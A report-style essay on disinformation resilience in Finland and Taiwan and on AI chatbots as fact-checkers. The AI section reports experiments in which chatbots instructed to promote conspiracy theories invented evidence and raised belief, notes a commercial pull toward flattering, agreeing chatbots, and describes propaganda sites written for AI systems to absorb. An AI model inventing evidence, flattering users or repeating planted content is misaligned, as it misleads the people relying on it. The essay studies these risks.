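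These studies did not test pupils in other countries, who may do worse. The comparison that people cite in Finland's favour is in Horn and Veermans's *Critical thinking efficacy and transfer skills defend against 'fake news'*. They gave tasks from Stanford University to 67 pupils at one international school in Finland, who did significantly better than Stanford's American samples of about 170. But international schools are not typical Finnish schools, and some of these pupils were not Finnish. In Quartz's *A study compared Finnish and American students' ability to detect fake news*, Sam Wineburg of Stanford says that different teams marked the two countries' answers, so differences in marking could explain the gap.

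The clearest trend among Finnish pupils is a decline in reading. Their average reading score in PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, fell from 547 in 2006 to 474 in 2025, according to the news site The Northern Voices. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* treats 20 points as roughly a year of schooling, which would make the fall equal to more than three and a half years. According to Helsinki Times' *Finland's PISA scores fall again in reading and maths* (2026), 7% of Finnish pupils were weak readers in 2006, and now more than one in four are below the basic level.

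Finland still scores above the OECD average of 461, and scores have fallen in most rich countries. Its latest drop in reading matched the average drop. But the Ministry of Education and Culture's *PISA 2025* (2026) reports that the share of weak pupils has grown faster in Finland than in the OECD as a whole. Finland also had the smallest share of pupils who said they made an extra effort when work got harder, at 41%. Checking a doubtful claim is often tedious, so willingness to make that effort could matter as much as reading skill.

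The decline suggests that Finland's present strengths may not last. The adults who came first in the OECD's test include those who were at school when Finnish reading was at its best, and the weaker readers of 2025 will gradually replace them. The decline does not show that media literacy lessons fail, since reading might have fallen further without them.

### Other explanations

If Finland's result comes from trust or honest government rather than from its curriculum, other countries will find it much harder to copy.

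High social trust is the most obvious alternative explanation for Finland's ranking. Finns trust other people more than the people of almost any other country in the index do. In addition, 50% of Finns told Lesher and colleagues that they trusted public media "a lot", compared with 11% of Poles. This trust would help the central bank calm a panic, but it would also make a convincing forgery of a Yle broadcast more damaging.

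Strong public media might also keep people away from worse sources. The countries that did best in the OECD's test were those where the fewest people got news from social media. Across all countries, people who trusted social media news a lot scored 54%, against 62% for those who trusted it little or not at all. These results fit that explanation, but it could also be that people who judge information poorly choose worse sources.

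Equality is harder to assess because Finland is more equal in some ways than in others. Differences between schools account for less than 10% of the variation in its pupils' science scores, compared with 31% across the OECD, so good teaching probably reaches children wherever they live. But differences within schools are much larger than average, and family background affects results about as much as elsewhere. Schools in Iceland and Norway differ from one another as little as Finland's do, but those countries' reading scores are below the OECD average.

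Finland's small language might reduce how many falsehoods Finns see, because few foreign propagandists can write convincing Finnish for an audience of 5.6 million. It cannot explain their test scores, though, since the researchers translated the claims for them. The language has not kept doubtful material out, either. The Lisbon Council's *Exposure to Misinformation (2022)* shows that 69.8% of Finns reported seeing untrue or doubtful content online, compared with 34.5% of Greeks. Finns may see more of it or may just be better at noticing it. AI systems that write fluent Finnish should weaken whatever protection the language still gives.

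The last possible explanation is civil defence. Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and has long prepared its whole society for war. Media education is part of that preparation, and the government's 2025 security strategy says that critical media literacy helps people identify foreign influence. Finns may therefore be more motivated to check a suspicious story, regardless of how well they can do it.

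### Why one country cannot settle it

*Resilience to Online Disinformation*, a 2020 article by the media researchers Edda Humprecht, Frank Esser and Peter Van Aelst, lists seven conditions that should make a society more vulnerable: polarisation, populist politics, low trust in news, weak public broadcasters, audiences with few news sources in common, heavy use of social media, and a large advertising market that makes false stories profitable. Using these conditions to compare 18 Western democracies, the researchers rated the northern European countries as resilient, but not polarised southern Europe or the United States.

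Schooling makes up 45% of the Media Literacy Index and is not among the seven conditions, but Finland does well by either method because it does well on nearly everything researchers think might matter. *Finland 2026*, from CMPF, a European centre that monitors media freedom, uses other organisations' ratings to rank the country fifth for press freedom, second for low corruption and first for trust in the media. Finland's success would look the same whether only one of these advantages helped, all of them did, or a long history of honest government had produced both the advantages and the good judgement.

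Countries that have some of the advantages and lack others are more informative. The table compares six countries' index scores with their rankings in the OECD's test, as Swissinfo reports them.

| Country | Index score | Trust in others (0–100) | Reading (0–100) | Place in the OECD's test of 21 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 71 | 89 | 64 | First |
| Norway | 70 | 93 | 58 | Top three |
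| United Kingdom | 62 | 59 | 66 | Top three |
| United States | 59 | 56 | 70 | Bottom third |
| France | 55 | 44 | 57 | Bottom third |
| Switzerland | 66 | 77 | 61 | Third from last |

Almost every explanation has the most trouble with Switzerland. It is rich and trusting, has a strong public broadcaster, and maintains bomb shelters for nearly its whole population, yet only Colombia and Brazil did worse. The United Kingdom did well despite having much lower trust than Finland and a language that propagandists everywhere can write. Reading scores do not explain the pattern either. Americans had the best reading scores in the table, and across all 21 countries Lesher and colleagues found no significant correlation between their results and 2022 PISA scores. The comparison is weak because the PISA scores come from teenagers rather than the adults who took the test, but it gives little support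 to an index that bases 40% of its total on PISA scores.

These comparisons cannot show which explanation is right, because 21 countries are too few to separate half a dozen overlapping causes, and many of their scores were close together. Comparing towns within Finland would be more useful, because local authorities write their own curricula from the national one, while people in neighbouring towns share a language, a broadcaster and roughly the same trust in the state. If pupils in towns that taught more media literacy judged sources better, the lessons would be a much more likely explanation.

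The OECD also plans to test pupils directly, in its *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy*. The most informative comparison will be between Finnish teenagers and foreign pupils who read equally well, because a Finnish lead could not be due to reading ability alone.

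## Taiwan: resisting disinformation under constant attack

Finland's lead over other countries is measured by tests and surveys, while Taiwan has had to resist real disinformation. China claims the island as its territory, has not ruled out taking it by force, and benefits if Taiwanese voters stop trusting their leaders and allies.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Sweden, asks experts how much false information foreign governments spread in each country. In March 2024, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that Taiwan had the worst score in the world for the eleventh year running, with Latvia second. The scores reflect expert opinion about how much false information is spread and do not measure how many people believe it. Experts in a country that worries about Chinese propaganda may also be quicker to notice it.

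Taiwan lacks several of Finland's advantages. Only three in ten Taiwanese trusted the media in 2022, according to a Reuters Institute survey cited by the Taipei Times (2024). Most big broadcasters and newspapers lean towards one of the two main parties. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held the presidency since 2016, wants to keep its distance from China, while the Kuomintang (KMT) favours closer ties. Propagandists in China also share a language with their audience. Some give themselves away by using simplified characters or phrases uncommon in Taiwan, but AI makes such slips easy to avoid.

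### What the campaigns spread

For *Fabricating the Facts*, Schneider (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on disinformation in Taiwan in the spring of 2025. One said that Chinese campaigns once promoted China but now aim to turn people against the United States and Japan, so that Taiwan feels isolated. Another said that Chinese accounts usually pick an existing quarrel, often a KMT criticism of the DPP, and amplify it. The material they spread can be true. Some accounts pose as ordinary Taiwanese who post jokes or English vocabulary, then slip in politics.

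*US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* analyses messages that users of the chat app LINE sent to Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking service. The largest group, with 10,826 messages, attacked Taiwan's relations with the United States. More than half of the stories in this group cast doubt on US capabilities, often by exaggerating the country's domestic troubles. A general impression of decline is much harder for fact-checkers to refute than an invented statistic. Such messages can make resistance look hopeless without mentioning Taiwan, China or any candidate.

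### How the defences work

About 83% of Taiwanese use LINE, and neither researchers nor moderators can see a rumour that spreads in a private family group. Cofacts relies on people in the group to report it. Someone who doubts a message forwards it to a chatbot, or adds the chatbot to the conversation. The message goes into a public database, where more than 2,000 volunteers, including teachers, doctors and retired people, help to check it. Cofacts grew out of g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, and has no ties to the government or any political party.

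Of 140,314 messages in the Cofacts database, volunteers marked 47% as rumours and 21% as not rumours. The rest were opinions or were not articles. About three in ten of the checkable messages were sound, and telling people so may help to keep doubt from turning into general scepticism. The system's weakness is that somebody has to be suspicious first, so Cofacts never receives a falsehood that everyone in a group believes.

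The Taiwan FactCheck Center does slower, professional work, such as interviewing witnesses and comparing documents. In *Taiwan's 2025 misinformation survey* (Sung, 2026), 79% of 2,755 respondents had heard of fact-checking organisations, up from 59% in 2023, and 67% had used their services. The respondents came from an online panel, so they may use the internet more than most people. Over 70% were confident that they could spot false AI-made content, which is worrying because people in some experiments did no better than chance at recognising AI faces.

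The government also answers rumours itself. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who served in the cabinet from 2016 to 2024 and became the first minister of digital affairs, made quick, funny replies official practice under the slogan "humor over rumor". Ministries tried to respond within hours, with a short text and a picture people would want to share. A joke can spread through the same chat groups as the rumour without insulting those who believed it.

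Tang also promoted online deliberation. Volunteers from g0v set up vTaiwan after the student-led Sunflower Movement of 2014, and people used it to vote on short statements about a policy, such as how to regulate Uber. They could add statements but not reply to one another, which left little room for insults. The software grouped people by how they voted and highlighted the statements that won support across the groups. This could help a divided society find what it agrees on, but vTaiwan only advised the government and reached a small part of the public. One of Schneider's interviewees recalled a "very beautiful vision" of digital participation that soured around 2018.

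The last part of the system is the law. The Anti-Infiltration Act makes it a crime for hostile foreign forces to take part in Taiwan's politics and media, and it penalizes spreading disinformation. Amendments in June 2023 set prison terms of up to seven years for making or spreading deepfakes to influence an election, according to the Thomson Foundation. But in 2022 the government withdrew a bill that would have made social media companies police their sites, after critics said it threatened free speech, according to PBS's *How Taiwan preserved election integrity by fighting back against disinformation*.

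Fraud was an easier subject. In March 2024, about 450 randomly invited citizens discussed scam advertisements in an online assembly run by Tang's ministry. Parliament passed an anti-fraud act that summer. It imposes large fines on platforms that fail to remove provably fake content, such as videos of celebrities promoting products they never endorsed, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. In December 2025, the interior ministry banned the Chinese app RedNote for not complying with anti-fraud rules. Such powers could also be used against political opponents. A critic of the DPP told Schneider that the authorities decide who counts as a fraudster, and that some KMT councillors had lost their accounts.

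### Alarm in 2018 and victory in 2020

Much of this system grew out of two shocks in 2018. In September, a typhoon stranded thousands of travellers at Kansai airport, near Osaka. Posts claimed that China had sent buses for its citizens while Taiwan's officials did nothing, and that Taiwanese had to call themselves Chinese to get a seat. In fact, the Japanese authorities had arranged transport for everyone. Taiwanese news media repeated the claims without checking them. Su Chii-cherng, Taiwan's representative in Osaka, killed himself, leaving a note about the news coverage.

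It is still unclear how much China is to blame. *Reactions to China-linked Fake News* (Bauer and Wilson, 2022) reports that journalists traced early posts to internet addresses in Beijing, but that an online influencer who supported the DPP also faced charges for stirring up criticism of Su.

The second shock was the local elections in November. Han Kuo-yu, a KMT populist with an enthusiastic online following, won the DPP stronghold of Kaohsiung, and the DPP kept only six of the 22 cities and counties. One of Schneider's interviewees blamed the losses on "huge disinformation", as many reformers did at the time. But there is no good estimate of how many votes disinformation changed, and the DPP had recently angered many voters by cutting public pensions.

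False stories targeted both sides before the presidential election of January 2020. One used photographs of unrelated marches to claim that Han's supporters were waving Chinese flags. Another claimed that invisible ink would turn every ballot into a vote for President Tsai Ing-wen of the DPP. Just before the election, parliament passed the Anti-Infiltration Act, which the KMT boycotted, warning that the DPP would use it against opponents. Tsai won with 57% of the vote. Months of police action against protesters in Hong Kong had frightened many Taiwanese voters, and probably helped her more than any fact-check did.

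In December 2019, Bauer and Wilson tested an official rebuttal in an experiment with 561 participants. One group read a real rumour that Tsai's government was considering leasing an island to the United States as a military outpost. Another read the rumour and the foreign ministry's denial, and a control group read neither. Approval of the DPP dipped among those who read only the rumour, and the denial restored it. But the denial's effect on belief in the rumour just missed statistical significance, and the rumour's average credibility rating was still above three on a seven-point scale.

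The clearest result was that the denial increased support for Taiwanese independence among supporters of both camps, although neither text mentioned China. Participants seem to have suspected a Chinese attack and united against it. This reaction makes Taiwan harder for Beijing to manipulate, but it does not require people to tell true stories from false ones. A true story could provoke the same reaction if people suspected that China was behind it.

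### Rumours in the pandemic

In February 2020, people rushed to buy toilet paper because of a rumour that factories were using up its raw material to make face masks. Premier Su Tseng-chang posted a cartoon of himself wiggling his bottom, with a caption pointing out that everyone has only one. The cartoon also explained that toilet paper and masks are made from different materials. The rush soon ended. The cartoon probably helped, but shops were also restocking.

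The rumours of 2021 were harder to laugh off. A large outbreak began in May, when hardly anyone in Taiwan had received a vaccine dose. The government accused China of blocking a purchase of the BioNTech vaccine, and the opposition accused the government of favouring a domestic one. One message sent to Cofacts claimed that the American company Moderna charged Americans $39 for two doses and Israel $50, and that Taiwan would have to pay at least $60 because the United States did not value it. Other messages were about deaths after vaccination. Officials could correct the false prices, but the vaccine shortage was real, and it made people ready to believe the rumours.

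By the end of the year, after supplies had arrived, about four in five people had received at least one dose. The rumours evidently did not put most people off, though it is unclear how many more would have been vaccinated without them. Vaccines were still a common subject of false messages when the next presidential campaign began.

### The fraud claims of 2024

Before the presidential election of January 2024, fact-checkers could prepare for many false claims because they had seen them before. Li (2024), in *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud*, found that nearly half of the fraud claims that the Taiwan FactCheck Center debunked in the weeks before the vote repeated or resembled rumours from earlier elections, such as ballot boxes with secret openings. News organisations and civic groups warned voters to expect more such rumours, an informal version of inoculation.

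Lai Ching-te of the DPP won with 40% of the vote, and both of his opponents conceded that night. Videos of supposed cheating then spread on TikTok and YouTube, some reaching millions of views. Most showed real events without their context. In Hsinchu, for example, officials had mistakenly added 100 votes to the totals of two candidates. Observers had the error corrected immediately, but the rumours left that out.

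Taiwan's vote counting makes such claims easy to check. Everyone votes in person on paper, and each polling station then becomes a counting station. Staff hold up every ballot and read it aloud, and anyone may watch and film. This openness made the misleading clips possible, but it also let fact-checkers identify the polling station, interview the staff, and compare their records with the official totals.

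Li, who works for the FactCheck Center, writes that the claims faded within days, but Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan faces post-election ballot fraud conspiracies* reports that many people still seemed to believe them. Ko Wen-je, the Taiwan People's Party (TPP) candidate, who came third, said three days after the vote that his party had videos of tampering, then retreated the next day. According to the Journal of Democracy, 57% of KMT voters distrusted the electoral system at the time of the election, while 66% of TPP voters trusted it. The fraud campaign then gained a lot of ground among TPP voters.

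Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Understanding Voter Fraud Misinformation Videos during the 2024 Taiwan Election on YouTube*, found that accounts aligned with the DPP made the most videos about the fraud claims and tended to refute them. These rebuttals may have failed to persuade some people who believed the claims, because a TPP supporter who suspected the DPP of cheating had little reason to trust a denial from an account aligned with it.

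A lot of AI-made content also spread during the election. Someone circulated a 300-page e-book of sexual allegations about Tsai, which puzzled researchers because few people would read it. GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan’s Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* (2024) explains that the book served as a script for dozens of videos, in which AI-generated presenters read out passages and cited it as their source. Fact-checkers took seven days to reach a firm conclusion about one deepfake, which would be far too slow in a bank panic.

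A much simpler rumour had a more visible effect. In late 2023, posts claimed that the government would admit 100,000 Indian workers and that they would endanger Taiwanese women. Many of the posts had suspiciously similar wording. The rumour led to a small street protest that December, which the German Marshall Fund's *Election Interference and Information Manipulation* describes as a novelty for Taiwan. An analyst told Schneider that cheap methods still worked, so there was little reason to use advanced ones. According to Taiwan News, researchers at Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence, could not separate manipulation from genuine opinion after the vote, so the effect of manipulation on the result is unknown.

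### Recalls and local elections

In 2025, campaigners with DPP support forced recall votes on 31 KMT legislators, whom they accused of serving Beijing's interests. Chinese officials and state media portrayed the campaign as Lai's attempt to make himself a dictator. The DPP's side exaggerated too. That spring, one of Schneider's interviewees complained that DPP politicians were warning that unless voters removed the opposition, Taiwanese children would end up like the people of Xinjiang, where China has detained Muslims on a huge scale. Government rebuttals could do little to settle this dispute because the governing DPP was part of it.

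All 31 legislators kept their seats. The result doesn't show how much Chinese messaging contributed, but it does show that fear of China has limits as a defence or a campaign strategy. Many voters evidently did not accept that removing the opposition was necessary to protect the country.

Taiwan faced heavier pressure in the local elections of 28 November 2026. Its National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed Chinese information in the first nine months of the year, a rise of about 48%, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). A total like this includes posts that nobody read, and the bureau is part of a DPP government. Officials also reported nearly 2,700 suspicious Threads accounts to Meta, which owns the platform. Researchers at Vanderbilt University described AI-generated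 personas that promoted pro-Beijing views, according to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026).

The DPP won ten of the 22 cities and counties, up from five in 2022, and the KMT won 11. The most closely watched race for a major city was in Taipei. Wu (2026) reports in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections* that the DPP's Puma Shen lost there by about eight points after Beijing had imposed sanctions on him. The campaign was mainly about local matters such as welfare. No study has yet estimated the effect of the AI personas, but they clearly did not prevent large gains by the party Beijing most dislikes.

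### Who counts as a liar

Most of Schneider's interviewees saw political division as a basic weakness. One fact-checker called it Taiwan's greatest weakness, and said that DPP supporters vastly overestimate how many KMT supporters want unification with China, while KMT supporters overestimate how many DPP supporters want formal independence. Most people in both camps prefer the status quo. If so, some of the most damaging false beliefs in Taiwan are about other Taiwanese, and chatbots and election laws do little to correct them.

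The parties also disagree about where falsehoods come from. The KMT has long said that the DPP's own online supporters spread most of them. But in October 2025, KMT leadership candidate Hau Lung-bin complained that foreign "cyberwarriors" were attacking him with fake accounts and AI-generated content. According to an opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025), this may have been the first time that major KMT figures had openly acknowledged Chinese disinformation in Taiwan's affairs.

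Fact-checkers have trouble staying out of this quarrel. Some get abusive messages almost every day. Supporters of all three parties accuse fact-checkers of bias when their own side's claims are refuted, and the most common accusation is that they favour the DPP. It does not help that Shen, the DPP's candidate in Taipei, used to chair Doublethink Lab. Even so, nearly 70% of people in Sung's survey had a good opinion of fact-checking organisations.

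Taiwan's defences also have practical gaps. Fraud videos drew more views on TikTok than on YouTube in 2024, and TikTok's Chinese owner has little reason to help Taiwanese researchers. Several interviewees worried about young people who use Chinese apps and overestimate their own judgement. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that media literacy training reaches too few people. Private LINE groups depend heavily on whoever runs them. In an experiment in Sung's survey, participants judged groups with active moderators the least vulnerable to falsehoods, although the experiment measured their impressions rather than the actual spread of falsehoods.

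### What a calm election shows

Shen called to congratulate the winner and urged his supporters to trust Taiwan's democracy, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026). Losing candidates still do this after years of foreign pressure, which is evidence of resilience, especially in institutions. A public vote count lets people accept a result without trusting the government or being good at spotting fakes.

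It is weaker evidence about what voters believe. No comparable country faced the same campaigns without Cofacts, quick rebuttals or election laws. The campaigns may also be less effective than their volume suggests. One analyst told Schneider that Chinese agencies each work to their own performance targets, which can reward quantity over persuasion. Taiwanese voters also know who is likely to be lying to them, an advantage that a country with less obvious enemies would lack.

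| Vote | Result for the DPP |
|---|---|
| Local elections, 2018 | 6 of 22 cities and counties |
| Presidential election, 2020 | Won with 57% |
| Local elections, 2022 | 5 of 22 cities and counties |
| Presidential election, 2024 | Won with 40%, but lost its majority in parliament |
| Recall votes, 2025 | No KMT legislator removed |
| Local elections, 2026 | 10 of 22 cities and counties |

Chinese pressure was heavy throughout these years, but the DPP's results rose and fell, so ordinary politics probably explains most of the movement. A small effect could still matter in a close race. The DPP won Yunlin county by 173 votes in 2026, so 87 people changing sides would have reversed the result. Sondagio's *Taiwan 2026 local elections* (2026) lists a court recount there from 7 December and another in Hualien, where the margin was 357 votes. In *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026), experts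 also say that disinformation can wear away trust in democracy without changing anyone's vote. Whether the losing sides accept the recounts will test that trust better than another concession after a clear defeat.

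## Whether AI tools will give every society the same filter

Taiwan depends on volunteers to check the rumours that people forward to Cofacts. Anyone with a phone can now ask a chatbot instead, in most languages and at any hour. If such tools become good, cheap and trusted everywhere, people in a country with weak schools and no fact-checkers might judge claims roughly as well as Finns do, and resilience would no longer give any society an advantage.

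### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether facts can change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had doubted. Each of the 2,190 American participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a conversation of about eight minutes.

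Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. In the first of two experiments, 27% of the people who discussed their theory with the chatbot came to think it was more likely false than true, compared with 2% of those who talked to the chatbot about something else. According to the Science Media Centre, fact-checkers rated 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims true. Most of the effect of political persuasion fades within months, so this drop in belief is unusually durable. People may find it easier to remember why a story is wrong than to keep a slightly changed opinion about a policy.

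To find out why the conversations worked, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| The AI had to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
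| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| The AI could not use facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference, although the experiment could not reliably detect differences of less than about six points. In a second experiment, a single message that answered the participant's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The researchers suggest that people could be similarly effective if they had the same evidence. AI makes it easy to get relevant facts on almost any subject.

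These participants were paid to take part, and few believers would ask a chatbot to argue with them. Conspiracy theories about new events are also harder to counter, because fewer facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered belief by about seven points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and by about six points more than a list of the known facts. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging patience and asking questions. Evidence that the conversations affected how participants judged later events was mixed. The experiments also started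 at least three days after each event, and a bank panic could be over by then.

### Checks that everyone can see

A bank customer who learns in a private conversation that a rumour is false still has to guess what her neighbours believe. A correction attached to the rumour reaches everyone who sees the rumour. X, formerly Twitter, does this with Community Notes. Users propose short notes on posts, other users rate them, and X displays only those approved by people who usually disagree with one another.

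Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how AI has changed X's Community Notes. They work on the system for X's parent company, so they have an interest in its success. They cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and others that found notes cut the spread of misleading posts by roughly half. Since September 2025, anyone who passes a quality check has been able to run an AI system that proposes notes. The number of notes X displays each day has since risen by 86%. The company's own AI writer wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026, though human raters still decide which ones appear.

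An independent test by Li and Bakker, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), also favoured the AI. Their system wrote 1,614 notes over three months, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters were about ten percentage points more favourable to the AI notes. The advantage was smaller among strongly partisan raters, especially on the right, and nearly disappeared on posts about AI-generated content. These ratings measure how helpful people found the notes, which is not quite the same as accuracy.

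In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests that users made in early 2026 to Grok, X's chatbot, to check whether a post was true. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts displayed a Community Note. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true, so by its ratings people doubted accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. Community Notes cannot help people who doubt an accurate post, because X does not display notes that confirm a post, although contributors had written 2,981 of them.

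A chatbot that can say "yes, this is true" could therefore reduce general scepticism, which many remedies increase. Grok's verdicts also seem to be nearly as reliable as professional fact-checkers'. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The disagreement among fact-checkers also shows that the truth of a post is often a matter of judgement.

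Grok is less useful for showing people where a claim came from. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, so readers had to take those answers on trust. Its replies are public but often reach few people, so they do less than a note to establish what everyone knows.

### Forecasts

AI could also help societies judge claims about the future. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) describes how developers might train systems to do this. Some AI systems would write questions about tomorrow's news, others would predict the answers, and others would check the predictions the next day. This would produce a lot of training data and a public record of how reliable each system is.

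For events up to a year away, he expects there to be too little data to train a system this way, but researchers could learn which kinds of reasoning lead to good forecasts and teach those. For events further away, results would come too late to learn from, and developers would have to rely on people's opinions of the reasoning. The tools will therefore probably be weakest on questions such as whether to start a war, where mistakes do the most harm.

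Access matters too. Finnveden expects the leading AI companies and governments to have a large head start, and thinks rival groups such as opposition parties should get powerful forecasting tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others. A government that kept the best AI adviser to itself would have an advantage over its own public and over other countries.

### Confident mistakes

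Chatbots often guess when they lack the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of them on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The table gives the firm's results for four leading models in October and November 2026, with an invented example in which each model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly.

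| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | about 1 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 3 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 15 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | about 18 |

Someone relying on the last model in this example would get many more falsehoods than someone relying on the first, even though the two models have equal knowledge. The figures do not predict error rates in everyday use, because the benchmark asks difficult questions. Newer models do not always guess less. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September, but rose to 59% with the next version.

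Errors about voting matter more directly to a democracy. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that 12% of chatbot answers to ordinary English questions about voting could seriously mislead a voter. One chatbot, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong election date. A broader test, described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers to election questions.

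AI tools have so far shown the same faults in many countries. A 2025 study by 22 public media organisations, including the German broadcaster DW, found significant problems in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news, regardless of language or country. On the BBC's own questions, according to the report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, the share with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier study. But The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites tests by the ratings company NewsGuard in which the share of answers repeating false claims about the news rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025.

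These error rates matter less if the alternative is worse. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to check sources, told NPR that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic". A chatbot that is wrong a quarter of the time could still improve the judgement of someone who would otherwise believe the story, but it could slightly worsen the judgement of a careful reader who stopped checking.

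### Planted stories and hidden instructions

Propagandists now have a reason to write for AI systems. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages, has few human readers, and researchers suspect that its owners want AI systems to absorb what it publishes. NPR's test suggests that leading chatbots resist most such propaganda. But planted pages should work best on topics with few other sources, such as a local rumour in a language with few speakers. People in rich countries with many newspapers would then get better answers from the same chatbot than people in countries with few.

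A chatbot's operator can do more damage than outsiders can. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans about conspiracy theories they were unsure of, then had a chatbot argue either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, the chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. AI is good at correcting people because it gives them facts, but it can also invent facts, and participants could not check them during the conversation.

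Several results were more encouraging:

- When a second conversation corrected the falsehoods, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.
- An instruction to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds. The remaining rise came partly from true facts in a misleading arrangement.
- People became much less willing to post in favour of a theory after the AI argued against it, but hardly more willing after it argued for one.

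The choice of model also mattered. When the researchers told four leading models to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. A country whose people used GPT-5.2 would have had some protection that their schools did not provide, as long as the company kept the model behaving this way.

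Users may not reward a company for doing so. In the first two experiments, participants thought the chatbot that supported their theory gave stronger arguments and was more collaborative than the one that challenged it. Across all four experiments, among conversations in which the chatbots followed their instructions, the one that argued against the theory got slightly better ratings. People do not always prefer flattery, but a company that measures only whether customers enjoy a conversation could easily train its chatbot to agree with them. Answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes researchers studying these differences, who say it is too early for firm conclusions.

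### What the tools depend on

During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, many people asked Grok whether pictures and videos were real. Grok had answered such questions badly during the shorter war in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). In 2026 it still missed some fakes, but it often cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 560 such mentions in 17 languages by the ceasefire on 8 April.

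On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing 160 children and five staff. Posts claimed that footage of the attack came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh's staff traced key videos to the school, and Grok repeated their findings. A chatbot can spread such findings worldwide within seconds, but someone who knew Iran had to check the footage first. The findings may also not reach the chatbot. In a survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' web crawlers, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

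AI tools may also reduce the number of people who help check claims. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports an estimate that Community Notes had fewer contributors, notes, ratings and requests in the three months after Grok arrived on X in March 2025 than it would have had without Grok. AI writers have since added more notes than were lost, but people still have to rate them. In February 2026, X also began letting Grok draft notes for contributors to improve, which *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines.

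Finnveden worries about a broader version of this. Handing thinking to AI might spread good judgement more evenly, but people would have less reason to reason well themselves, because AI would make the decisions that matter. The decline in Community Notes shows that people checked less, but not that they became worse at checking. Experiments by Costello and colleagues give some evidence against the worry, since people who used AI often were harder for a chatbot to persuade than people who rarely used it. However, this could reflect who chooses to use AI rather than an effect of using it.

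### Whether everyone will use the same tools

Shulman hopes that rival groups will come to trust AI advisers when systems they have built separately give the same answers. The evidence so far is mixed. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, examined about 1.7 million fact-checking requests on X. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity, a rival chatbot, were more likely to be Democrats. When both chatbots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated it true and the other false. People's reactions to Grok's verdicts also split along party lines when they knew the verdicts came from Grok.

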